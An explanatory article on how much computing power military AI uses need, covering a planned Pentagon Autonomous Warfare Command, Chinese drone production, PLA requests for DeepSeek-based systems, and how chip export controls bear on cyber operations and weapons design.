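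The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together. An internal memo of 30 November 2026 sets a target for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, DefenseScoop reported in December. A single command could set common standards and stop the services from buying systems that cannot work together, but it is still only a plan.

China has an advantage in making drones and other unmanned vehicles. At a parade in September 2025 it showed unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Its commercial factories make most of the world's small drones, so it could probably replace lost drones faster than the United States in a long war. The United States has more experience of using AI in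 combat.

### How much compute military uses need

Many military uses need very little compute. A drone's image-recognition model that took 10 billion operations per image and examined 30 images a second would need 0.3 trillion operations a second. That is about one five-hundredth of what an Nvidia H20 can do, and a chip like those in phones could handle it. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, an earlier procurement study, suggested that the PLA might put AI directly on its vehicles and weapons because it expects an enemy to attack its networks.

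Language models for translating documents or summarising intelligence need more compute, but still little by the standards of a frontier lab. A model with 70 billion parameters, the size of the DeepSeek model in the PLA laboratory's request, takes up 70 gigabytes of memory at 8 bits per parameter. One Ascend 950PR could hold it and produce up to 23 tokens a second for a single user. The laboratory's 16 H100s are a tiny amount of compute for a country. Huawei's estimated output for 2026, 880,000 H100-equivalents, could supply 55,000 such laboratories.

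Beijing can also give the army priority over civilian customers. For uses like these, the export controls therefore affect the military balance much less than they affect frontier models.

McFaul and Bresnick disagree, partly because the PLA depends on civilian labs. Those labs train China's best models, often on American chips, and the PLA then uses the models. If chip controls delay the labs by six months, they may delay the PLA too, even if it has enough chips to run the finished models.

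Cyber operations are the clearest case in which both better models and more chips would help. The PLA has asked for a cyber training system that works with DeepSeek and offers "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". American models were still clearly better at such attacks in the summer of 2026. More chips allow more copies of a model to run at once. If one copy had a 1% chance of finding a usable flaw each day, 100 copies would find about one flaw a day and 10,000 copies about 100, until they began finding the same ones.

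Planning and weapons design could also take a lot of compute. A commander's staff might test a plan against thousands of possible enemy responses, with AI agents playing both sides. Engineers designing a missile or an aircraft run many simulations, and AI can help them choose which designs to try. Baptista reported that some US lawmakers oppose selling advanced Nvidia chips to China because they expect the chips to speed up weapons design and intelligence analysis.

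This argument is convincing for cyber operations, where a lag of a few months can decide whether an attack succeeds. It is weaker for weapons design, because a new missile takes years to test and build, and China had supercomputers for such work long before the AI boom. The PLA's published requests are mostly for small experiments. Requests for thousands of chips at a time would suggest that its needs had grown enough for China's chip shortage to hold it back directly.
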